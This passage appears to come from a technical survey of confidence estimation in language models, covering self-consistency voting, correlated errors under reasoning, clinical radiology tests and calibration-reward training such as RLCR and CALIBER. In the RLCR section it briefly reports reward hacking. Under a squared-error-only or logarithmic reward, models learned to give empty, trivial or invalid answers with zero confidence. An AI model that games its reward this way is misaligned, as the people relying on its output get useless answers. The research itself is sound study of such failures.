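The effect of more reasoning on factual questions depends on whether the model can look up outside information. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which ask for facts that are hard to find. With a search tool, more reasoning raised the share of correct answers from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered the share of wrong ones from 16.6% to 8.0%, so accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 71% to 87%. Without search, using nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens left the share of correct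 answers unchanged and raised the share of wrong ones by more than ten percentage points.

Lacombe and colleagues found an even larger effect: search raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the IPCC labels from 45.0% to 88.3%. Some of this gain may come from finding the labels themselves, because the IPCC prints them next to the statements in reports that are freely available online. Even without search, a small classifier trained on 7,794 labelled statements correctly predicted 53.7% of the labels, more than any reasoning model in the study, so examples of how the experts use their labels helped more than additional reasoning about the claims.

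An operator cannot tell from low confidence in a direct answer which of these situations she is in. Ding and colleagues tried to save computation by letting Qwen3.5-27B think only when its confidence in a direct answer fell below a threshold. To stay within about one point of the accuracy it reached by always thinking, the model had to think about 62.4% of the decisions, though the researchers had aimed for no more than half. The model was rightly unsure of the chess puzzles, so the system sent 97.8% of them to longer thinking, but it gained little from doing so.

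In three of the four models, asking the model whether a decision could be made "at a glance", without calculation or chained rules, ranked decisions by the benefit of more thinking more accurately than confidence did. On Qwen3.5-27B, however, it was clearly worse than confidence at predicting whether the direct answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.705 against 0.803. An operator may therefore need two scores, one to decide whether a question deserves more thinking and another, fitted at the thinking budget the model used, to decide whether to accept the answer.

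## Repeated sampling with reasoning switched on and off

An operator can also use test-time compute to generate more answers instead of longer ones. Self-consistency scores the most common answer by its share of the samples. This method depends on an assumption about how models make mistakes, which can hold in one domain and fail in another.

### When a vote finds the right answer

A question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. If a model's wrong answers vary from sample to sample, only right answers recur often, so agreement between samples is evidence that an answer is correct.

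But the samples all come from the same model. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives a particular answer. Over $K$ independent samples, the share of that answer averages $q$, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{K}}$$

As the number of samples grows, the share that give a particular answer gets closer to $q$, the model's probability of giving that answer. But $q$ can differ from the probability that the answer is right.

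Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. As samples are added, the vote converges on the wrong answer, with a share near 0.6. Going from 8 to 64 samples cuts the standard error of that share from 0.17 to 0.06, but the vote still favors the wrong answer. The returned answer also becomes less accurate with more samples. A single sample is right 30% of the time, a vote over 8 samples about 18% (if ties are broken at random), and a vote over 64 samples less than 1%.

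If the same model instead divided the other 70% evenly among seven wrong answers, a vote over many samples would almost always pick the right answer, but that answer's share of the vote would be only 0.3. The same accuracy per sample can therefore produce a score that is far too high or far too low, depending on how the errors are spread.

Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, gives the favourable case a limit. If the chance $p$ of a right answer is above one half,

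$$P(\text{vote is wrong}) \le \exp\bigl(-2K(p-\tfrac{1}{2})^2\bigr)$$

If each of 64 independent samples is right with probability $p = 0.7$, a majority vote is wrong at most 0.6% of the time. When $p$ is below one half, the result depends on whether the most common wrong answer is more probable than the right one. If it is, extra samples make the wrong answer look more certain.

Small models are often in that position on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) studied GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. These percentages ignore the size of each change, so overall accuracy did not necessarily fall. A drop from 10% to zero on one question counts as much as a rise from 60% to 95% on another.

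The operator cannot tell these questions apart beforehand. Bahuguna tried to do so with token entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about each next token, and failed. Leaving out the answer token barely changed the average entropy over a 602-token chain of reasoning, so the average mostly measured how fluently the model wrote. Formatting tokens had a similar effect on sequence probability in name extraction.

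### One model in two modes

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) examines how reasoning affects repeated errors by comparing Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes, which share the same weights. Althoubi used the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions with the same prompt, sampling settings and grader in both modes, and drew eight samples for each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. MATH-500, AIME and AMC ask for free answers to mathematics problems, while GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice, with four and ten options respectively.

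The main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong samples for the same problem, picked at random, give the same answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give answer $a$,

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose six of eight samples are wrong. If they split 4-1-1 among three answers, the index is $12/30 = 0.4$, and the most common wrong answer beats the right one by four votes to two. If they split 2-2-2, the index is $6/30 = 0.2$, and the right answer ties with three wrong ones. If all six differ, the index is 0, and the right answer wins with two votes.

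The table also shows the share of problems for which fewer than half of the model's usable samples are right.

| Benchmark | Model | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
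| AIME | 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

The collision index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. If reasoning made no difference, the probability of ten rises out of ten would be about 0.001. This calculation is valid only if the comparisons are independent, but both models belong to one family and answered the same problems. Only six of the ten differences are clearly above zero individually, so the evidence for an effect is that all ten are in the same direction.

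Reasoning also makes the model more accurate, so the index covers fewer problems with reasoning on, and probably harder ones. On MATH-500, the 8B model made at least two errors on 25 problems with reasoning and on 117 without. Althoubi therefore repeated the ten comparisons using only problems where both modes had at least two errors. One comparison had too few such problems, and the index rose in all of the other nine, by a median of 0.124.

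Althoubi also points out that the 8B model produced 339 distinct answers on MATH-500 with reasoning and 522 without. This is weaker evidence because the model gave about 170 wrong samples with reasoning and 620 without, so the number of distinct answers would have fallen even if its errors had been just as varied.

Mistakes in the answer keys could also explain part of the effect. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that reasons well may give the true answer every time, which the index counts as a repeated error. Comparing the same problems in both modes does not rule this out. This explanation is less plausible for AIME, which has official answers, and the index rose there too.

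### Repeated errors on fewer problems

If errors repeat more often, voting should help less, and the results at first seemed to show this. Althoubi had added two Olmo-3-Think models, which reason, and two Gemma 3 models, which do not. With each Qwen3 model counted once per mode, there were eight models in total. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points for the four models without reasoning and by 1.1 points for the four with it.

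Althoubi withdrew the claim based on this threefold difference. The reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time, which left them little room to improve. The share of the available room that voting captured,

$$\frac{\text{acc}_8-\text{acc}_1}{1-\text{acc}_1}$$

was 25.0% with reasoning and 24.9% without. On the other four benchmarks, it was 16.3% with reasoning and 9.1% without. Althoubi also dropped the rate of unanimously wrong problems as a second measure of repeated errors, because it too depends on how much room for improvement a model has.

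The last two columns of the table help explain why voting did not do worse. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems where most of Qwen3's samples were wrong fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Althoubi describes these as the problems that voting can decide, because the right answer nearly always wins when most samples are right. This overstates the role of voting a little, since the group includes problems with no right samples, which voting cannot solve.

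On problems where at least one sample was right but fewer than half were, the 8B model's vote found the right answer 6.7% of the time with reasoning and 13.0% without. The 32B model's vote found it 14.9% of the time with reasoning and 20.1% without. Reasoning would lower these rates if it made the models repeat the same wrong answer more often, but there were too few of these problems to rule out chance ($p = 0.10$ across all eight models). Althoubi does not claim to have shown that reasoning makes voting worse.

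A gate needs agreement to rank answers well, not just to choose them. With reasoning on, self-consistency did this slightly worse.

| Model | AUROC on MATH-500, reasoning off | Reasoning on | AUROC on the other four benchmarks, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.956 | 0.939 | 0.893 | 0.830 |

Sampling with reasoning off did better than with reasoning on in only three of the five benchmarks. The drop from MATH-500 to the other benchmarks is larger than the difference between the two modes, and it appears in both. Poor transfer of a learned pattern cannot be the cause of this drop, because self-consistency is not fitted to any data.

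Part of the fall comes from multiple choice, where a model can be right by luck. Althoubi assumes that a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. With accuracy $a$ and a chance $c$ of guessing right, $a = k + (1-k)c$, and therefore

$$k = \frac{a-c}{1-c}, \qquad \text{highest possible AUROC} = \frac{k}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-k)c}{a}$$

The first term covers answers that the model gets right without guessing, which a perfect score ranks above every error. The second covers lucky guesses, which no score can distinguish from unlucky ones. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of the GPQA answers that the grader could read. By this calculation, it got 18% of the answers right without guessing, and lucky guesses made up 53% of its correct answers. Its AUROC could then be at most 0.735, so the observed 0.605 is less poor than it looks. Moving from free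 answers to multiple choice should therefore lower AUROC, even if agreement works as well as before.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Plain voting gives every sample one vote. A system could instead give more weight to samples in which the model seems more confident and choose the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_a \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathbf{1}[y_k = a]$$

Althoubi tested seven ways of setting the weights $w_k$. Six used one signal each: a probe, token entropy, the log-probability of the answer, output length, agreement, or the number of hedging words such as "maybe". The seventh used a combination of all six, fitted on MATH-500. Across eight models and five benchmarks, this makes 280 tests.

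Weighted voting showed no significant improvement over plain voting in any test after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five tests had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The two methods gave the same result in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The average gain was 0.15 percentage points on MATH-500 and 0.6 on the much smaller AIME. The tests cannot rule out gains this small, but an operator would hardly notice them.

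Weighting the samples changes so little because their token probabilities rarely differ enough to overturn a majority. If the samples split six to two, the two dissenting samples need an average weight more than three times that of the other six to win. In Bahuguna's data, samples that disagreed with the most common answer still gave their own answer with a median margin of at least 20.4 nats, a probability ratio of about 700 million to one.

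These results cover the use of confidence scores as weights, but not filtering, which keeps only the most confident samples. Filtering helped Li and colleagues' model after reinforcement learning but not after other training. Althoubi also did not test models trained to state calibrated confidence, whose scores might make better weights.

A signal's usefulness can also depend on whether reasoning is on. In the combined score for Qwen3-8B, answer log-probability had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. With reasoning on, therefore, a higher answer log-probability was a sign of error among samples with equal values on the other five signals. Althoubi suggests that the reasoning has already committed the model to an answer before it writes the answer token, so the probability reflects how firm that commitment is rather than whether the answer is right.

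For the 32B model, the weight was negative in both modes (−0.080 and −0.379), and Althoubi claims a reversal only for the 8B model. The evidence for that reversal is weak, because the weights come from a single fit without uncertainty intervals, and a signal that correlates with correctness on its own can still get a negative weight when combined with others. Answer log-probability also ranked answers better outside MATH-500 in six of the eight models, so a weight fitted on MATH-500 may be wrong for other datasets.

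The combined score did not improve on plain agreement outside the benchmark used to fit it. Its AUROC was 0.012 higher over all five benchmarks. On the four benchmarks not used for fitting, it was 0.0003 lower, and five of the eight models did worse with the combined score.

Moving the combined score between model families hurt calibration more than ranking. Althoubi fitted one version on Gemma 3 and applied it to Olmo 3. Its AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.870 for a version fitted on Olmo 3, but its ECE was 0.343, compared with 0.097. As with the probe fitted on Wikipedia questions, the ranking largely held, but a threshold set on the original model would fail.

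Output length was the signal that transferred least well between benchmarks. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.93 on MATH-500, where models write more on problems they find hard, but it was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other benchmarks for all eight models. The number of hedging words also looked useful, with an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. But longer outputs contain more of these words, and the AUROC dropped to 0.474 after Althoubi removed the effect of length.

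### An audit of agreement on science questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Kaihua Ding, July 2026) examined agreement with many more samples per question. It reports on 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course collected as an assignment, drawing 50 per question from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. These OpenAI models date from April 2025 and do not reason at length before answering. The table shows the results on GPQA Diamond.

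| Model | Accuracy of the vote | Answers with agreement of at least 0.8 | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the answer was still wrong 48% of the time (95% interval: 40% to 56%). Accepting only answers that reach this level of agreement would keep 77% of the model's answers and raise accuracy only from 48% to 52%. For mini with step-by-step reasoning, the same threshold would raise accuracy by 14 percentage points. GPT-4.1, the largest model, repeated its answers most often and gained the least accuracy from the threshold.

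The comparison does not contradict Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes errors repeat. Step-by-step prompting barely changed mini's average agreement but made the vote right more often, so the answers its samples agreed on were also right more often. The paper calls the improvement in the link between agreement and correctness marginal because the uncertainty is large.

Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding drew 50 samples from mini and GPT-4.1 on 48 questions, with the options in their original order and in each of two random orders. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of mini's questions and 56% of GPT-4.1's. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, although it should have been right 25% of the time. A score near 1 can therefore mean that the model strongly prefers a particular letter. Shuffling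 the options between samples would remove some of this false agreement.

Shuffling also lowered accuracy, from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. With 48 questions, the intervals overlap, so the size of each drop is uncertain.

The course data have serious weaknesses. Participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record which version of each model they used. Some reference answers also appear to be wrong, which makes correct, consistent answers look like confident errors. Ding repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 and mini on 48 questions with recorded versions and a fixed prompt. Both models were 48% accurate, and GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more often (0.89 on average, compared with 0.82). This reproduced the higher agreement at equal accuracy, but the difference in calibration was too small to be significant.

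A further check used newer Claude models and ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 had an agreement of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. But its overall accuracy was 58%, far below the nearly 90% that Gemini 3 Flash Preview reached on such questions in Rodionov and colleagues' test. The choice of questions, the answer keys or the request for a direct answer may have produced more errors than normal use would, so the error rates in this audit should not be taken as estimates for current models.

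### Radiology questions with different evidence

In a hospital, the material in the prompt may change while the question stays the same. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 open models on 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. A radiologist had marked the options that could lead to serious harm if someone acted on them, and choosing a marked wrong option counted as a high-risk error.

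Its confidence score uses entropy to measure how stable the answer is over repeated samples, and equals 1 when every sample gives the same option. The last column below divides the published rate of high-risk errors with a score of at least 0.80 by the rate of all high-risk errors. This is roughly the share of high-risk errors that would get through if only answers scoring at least 0.80 were accepted.

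| Material in the prompt | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk errors scoring at least 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 67% |
| Text from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 59% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 78% |
| As much retrieved text as fits | 74.0% | 10.6% | 57% |
| Explanation written by a radiologist | 94.1% | 2.6% | 62% |
| The same explanation with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 66% |

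The multi-step search made the models more accurate than the single search did, but also more consistent when they made high-risk errors. The average score of these errors rose from 0.878 with the question alone to 0.930 with the multi-step search, while that of right answers rose only from 0.949 to 0.968. If an operator chose a threshold without retrieval and then added this search, a smaller share of the high-risk errors would reach reviewers.

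Wind and colleagues also tested voting with eight of the models, under three of the conditions. Most models gave 20 samples per question, but one DeepSeek model gave five and another gave three. When the models were given only the question, accuracy rose from 79.3% with a single answer to 80.0% with voting, and high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%. With text from a single search, high-risk errors fell from 7.4% to 6.9%, and with the distracting sentence they stayed at 2.8%. Voting changed little because the models gave nearly the same answer every time, with an average score of 0.967 on the question alone.

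Voting among different models did not reliably solve the problem. In one group of three, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1 all chose the same wrong option on 7% of the questions. When they all received the same retrieved text, this rose to 9%, although the group's accuracy improved from 85.5% to 87.0%.

A radiologist who knew the right answers wrote the explanations, so real search results are unlikely to be as good. The risk labels are also partly a matter of judgement, since a second radiologist agreed with them on 59.8% of the options. Wind and colleagues conclude that confidence does not separate safe from unsafe answers, but they compare average scores and do not report an AUROC. Averages can be close even if a score ranks answers fairly well, especially when most right answers have the maximum score.

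### Where sampling still helps

Agreement between answers is informative even in current models. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They compared the answer to each question with the answers to three altered versions of it, with changes such as new wording or reordered options. This is a broader test than sampling repeatedly from one prompt.

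Overall, 8.7% of the answers were wrong. The error rate was 5.8% among answers with a consistency score of at least 0.8 and 33.7% among the rest. Accepting only the higher-scoring answers would therefore have cut the error rate by about a third while keeping nearly 90% of the answers. However, that group was so large that it still contained 60% of all errors.

Zhang and colleagues stress that this result hardly depends on the threshold. With four answers, however, one differing answer lowers their score to 0.59, so almost any threshold between 0.6 and 1 accepts only unanimous answers, and raising it cannot remove more errors. The two models also shared 159 consistent errors, compared with 45 expected if they failed independently, which limits how many errors a second model can catch. When extracting names from news and tweets, Zheng and colleagues' small model likewise repeated its most conspicuous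 mistakes in every sample.

In a simulation on the course data, Ding saved computation by stopping once the samples showed a clear consensus. This took an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50 and left the error rate of the vote unchanged. The stopping rule only has to predict the result of the full vote, and it can do that well even if that result is wrong.

Reasoning can be a better use of tokens than voting. On MATH-500, a single answer from Qwen3-8B with reasoning was right 94.8% of the time and took about 5,300 tokens. A vote over eight answers without reasoning was right 89.4% of the time and took about 9,600 tokens. Repeated errors matter less to an operator if there are far fewer of them, but those that remain are harder to catch by sampling.

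To learn what agreement is worth in a particular domain, the operator has to check some answers. Mouzouni proposes that a person check the most common answer to each of 50 to 100 questions. If $m$ of $n$ answers are right, the system's reliability level is

$$\frac{m}{n+1}$$

With 46 right answers out of 50, this level is 90%. GPT-4.1 nano reached 89.8% on school mathematics and 66.5% on MMLU, so the level in one domain is a poor predictor of the level in another. The guarantee holds on average over questions like those checked, not for each answer, and it requires a new sample when the domain changes.

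## Models trained to state calibrated confidence, tested outside the training domain

Operators of a finished model can only filter or rescale the confidence it states, but developers can reward a model during training for stating accurate confidence. Several groups trained models this way in 2025 and 2026, mostly open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and then tested them on subjects the training had not covered.

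### Why a reward for correctness hides doubt

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at each question, and a program gives each attempt 1 point if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average. "I don't know" scores 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average. A stated confidence does not affect the reward, so training does nothing to make it accurate.

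Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model answered 63.0% of test questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same values it would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Their alternative, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. With $c = 1$ for a right answer, $c = 0$ for a wrong one, and $q$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

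$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2 = 2q - q^2$, and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is a penalty that is zero only when $q = p$, so the best confidence to state is the true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.09 for stating 0.3 and −0.4 for stating 1.

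Under this formula, the same gain in accuracy also earns more reward when accuracy is already high. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, while raising it from 85% to 90% adds 0.0875. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.05 in either case. In principle, RLCR therefore gives a model less incentive to improve on questions it nearly always gets wrong, though RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1%) was almost the same as with a correctness-only reward.

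The reward needs both the correctness term and the squared-error term. With the squared error alone, an answer with accurate confidence earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct. This reward is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared error alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero.

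Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, can cause the same problem. The expected reward for an answer with accurate confidence becomes

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns exactly 0, so it pays better than an honest attempt at any fairly hard question. In a toy task of predicting the next draw from five options, a model with this reward gave an invalid answer almost every time. On HotpotQA the same reward did not lead to such behaviour, and the results were only slightly worse than RLCR's.

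### From HotpotQA to six other datasets

Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with eight paragraphs each. They removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The table compares it with the model before training and with a model trained only for correctness. It also includes two scores fitted on the correctness-only model's graded answers, one from a linear probe and one from a separate 7B classifier.

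| Confidence score | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, six other datasets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Probe, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Classifier, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
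| Stated, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

As with the probe fitted on Wikipedia questions, RLCR's ranking of answers by confidence mostly held on the new datasets, where its average AUROC was almost the same. Its ECE was seven times as high, but still about half that of the untrained model and less than half that of the model trained for correctness alone.

The average also hides large errors in opposite directions.

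| Dataset | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Given the accuracies, the scores must have been mostly too high on SimpleQA and mostly too low on CommonsenseQA. If nearly all the calibration errors on each dataset were in that direction, average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. That is a difference of 15 points, while accuracy differed by 79. The model had learned to express doubt, but its confidence varied far too little with the difficulty of a new subject. A gate with one threshold for both datasets would send many correct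 everyday answers to reviewers while accepting invented facts.

An operator who only needed calibrated scores would have done better to grade a sample of answers from each dataset and use the model's estimated accuracy as the confidence for every answer. Using the model's overall accuracy on each dataset in this way would have given an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.21 for the stated confidence. However, a constant score cannot rank answers within a dataset, while the trained confidence ranked them fairly well on all datasets except SimpleQA and GPQA.

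Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on other datasets, and its responses were about half as long. Asking the correctness-trained model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on other datasets. RLCR also worked with two other models. OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.20 on other datasets. Qwen3-8B, unusually, was better calibrated on other datasets (0.17) than on HotpotQA (0.23).

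Training can also make the answers themselves less accurate in a new domain. Damani and colleagues trained another version on mathematics after showing it 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. It had the best ECE of their mathematics-trained models on other subjects (0.18), but its accuracy there was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The model often worked out the right answer and then entered an unrelated number as its final answer, so a confidence score that fit its reasoning could be wrong for the answer it submitted. Adding a warning about this mismatch to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, though the ECE rose to 0.21.

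### Confidence before and after reasoning

An RLCR model states its confidence once, after answering. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, published in June, asked for it twice. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate its expected accuracy on the question, while afterwards it can judge a particular answer. CALIBER therefore trains each score on its own target. If $N$ attempts at question $x$ have outcomes $c_1, \dots, c_N$, the target for the first score is the share that succeeded,

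$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}c_j$$

and the target for the second is the outcome $c_i$ of that attempt. Apart from constants and a bonus for the correct format, the reward is

$$R_i = c_i - \bigl(q_i^{\text{before}} - \hat{p}(x)\bigr)^2 - \bigl(q_i^{\text{after}} - c_i\bigr)^2$$

Finlay and colleagues found that they had to begin by training the first score alone. All attempts at a question share the same target for this score, so its rewards differ little between attempts, and the other two rewards outweigh these small differences. Without this initial training, the model ended up using only a handful of values for the score.

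Two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, were trained on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The same models were also retrained with a version of RLCR, which makes the comparison fairer than one between separate papers. The table gives the ECE of the final confidence.

| Model | Reward | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Correctness only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
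| 7B | RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| 7B | CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B | Correctness only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| 30B | RLCR | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| 30B | CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

The mathematics results make every method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose which training checkpoint to report by its results on the same 1,000 problems. They did not choose checkpoints again for the other three datasets. CALIBER had a lower ECE than RLCR on all three, and its result for the 30B model on GPQA is the best calibration outside the training subject in any of these experiments.

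The models remained badly calibrated on SimpleQA, where they answered only about 5% of questions correctly. If nearly all of CALIBER's scores were too high, its average confidence was roughly 35% for the 7B model and 45% for the 30B model. After training on mathematics, RLCR had a similarly high ECE on SimpleQA in both groups' tests, 0.546 for the 7B Cohere model and 0.54 for Damani's Qwen2.5-7B.

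CALIBER improved calibration much more than it improved the ranking of answers by confidence. For the 7B model, its AUROC was slightly below RLCR's on GPQA (0.585 against 0.601) and TriviaQA (0.809 against 0.814) and slightly above it on SimpleQA. For the 30B model, CALIBER's AUROC on GPQA was 0.731 against RLCR's 0.618, but RLCR had also lost accuracy there, with 42.8% of answers correct against CALIBER's 58.0%. A simpler method, which states confidence only after the answer and uses the share of successful attempts as its target, ranked answers better than CALIBER in five of the six comparisons outside mathematics. An operator who can grade some answers and set their own confidence threshold may therefore gain little from CALIBER's better ECE.

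To test whether the choice of targets matters, Finlay and colleagues swapped them, so that the first score aimed at the outcome of one attempt and the second at the share of successes. The swap barely changed the 7B model's ECE on mathematics, the training subject (0.024 instead of 0.028). But the swapped version had a higher ECE on all three other datasets, for example 0.128 instead of 0.082 on TriviaQA. Testing only on mathematics would have missed this difference. For the 30B model, the gaps may not be due to the targets alone, because the paper describes a head start of 400 steps for the swapped version, while CALIBER had 100.

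### Trained on mathematics, asked about facts

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (October 2026), in *TTCL*, report much less favourable results for RLCR and use its failure to motivate a method for adapting confidence during use. They trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics problems, with its thinking mode switched off, and tested it on competition mathematics (AMC and AIME) and on factual questions, including Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into Google.

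| Test | Accuracy after RLCR | ECE before RLCR | ECE after RLCR | AUROC after RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 80.6% | 0.338 | 0.080 | 0.866 |
| AIME 2024 | 35.4% | 0.753 | 0.100 | 0.936 |
| TriviaQA | 25.7% | 0.735 | 0.599 | 0.691 |
| HotpotQA | 14.1% | 0.822 | 0.633 | 0.696 |
| Natural Questions | 12.6% | 0.873 | 0.730 | 0.658 |
| SimpleQA | 2.8% | 0.906 | 0.768 | 0.591 |

The model's confidence fell with its accuracy between the easier AMC problems and the hard AIME ones, so it had not simply learned to state a fixed number. Its confidence averaged somewhere around 45% on AIME but about 86% on Natural Questions, where only one answer in eight was right. The model seems to have learned to recognize signs of a doubtful mathematics solution that are absent when it misremembers a fact.

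Grading may exaggerate the failure. Before RLCR, Qwen3-8B answered 24.1% of the TriviaQA questions correctly in this test. The older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.8% in Damani's test, where a language model judged the answers and could accept different wordings. If Zhang and colleagues graded more strictly, some of the answers they counted as confident errors were correct. This could explain part of the contrast with CALIBER's experiment, in which RLCR had an ECE of 0.161 on TriviaQA after training on mathematics, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since every group got poor results on SimpleQA.

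Transfer in the other direction, from factual questions to mathematics, was much better. The researchers trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on factual questions and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. On four of the five, including AMC (0.103 against 0.131), its ECE was lower than that of the same model trained on mathematics. However, it was less accurate, and it ranked right answers above wrong ones less well on all five sets, with an AUROC of 0.779 against 0.865 on AMC. Judging by the ECE figures, training on facts seems to set the overall level of confidence in mathematics about as well as training on mathematics does, although Zhang and colleagues present transfer as poor in both directions.

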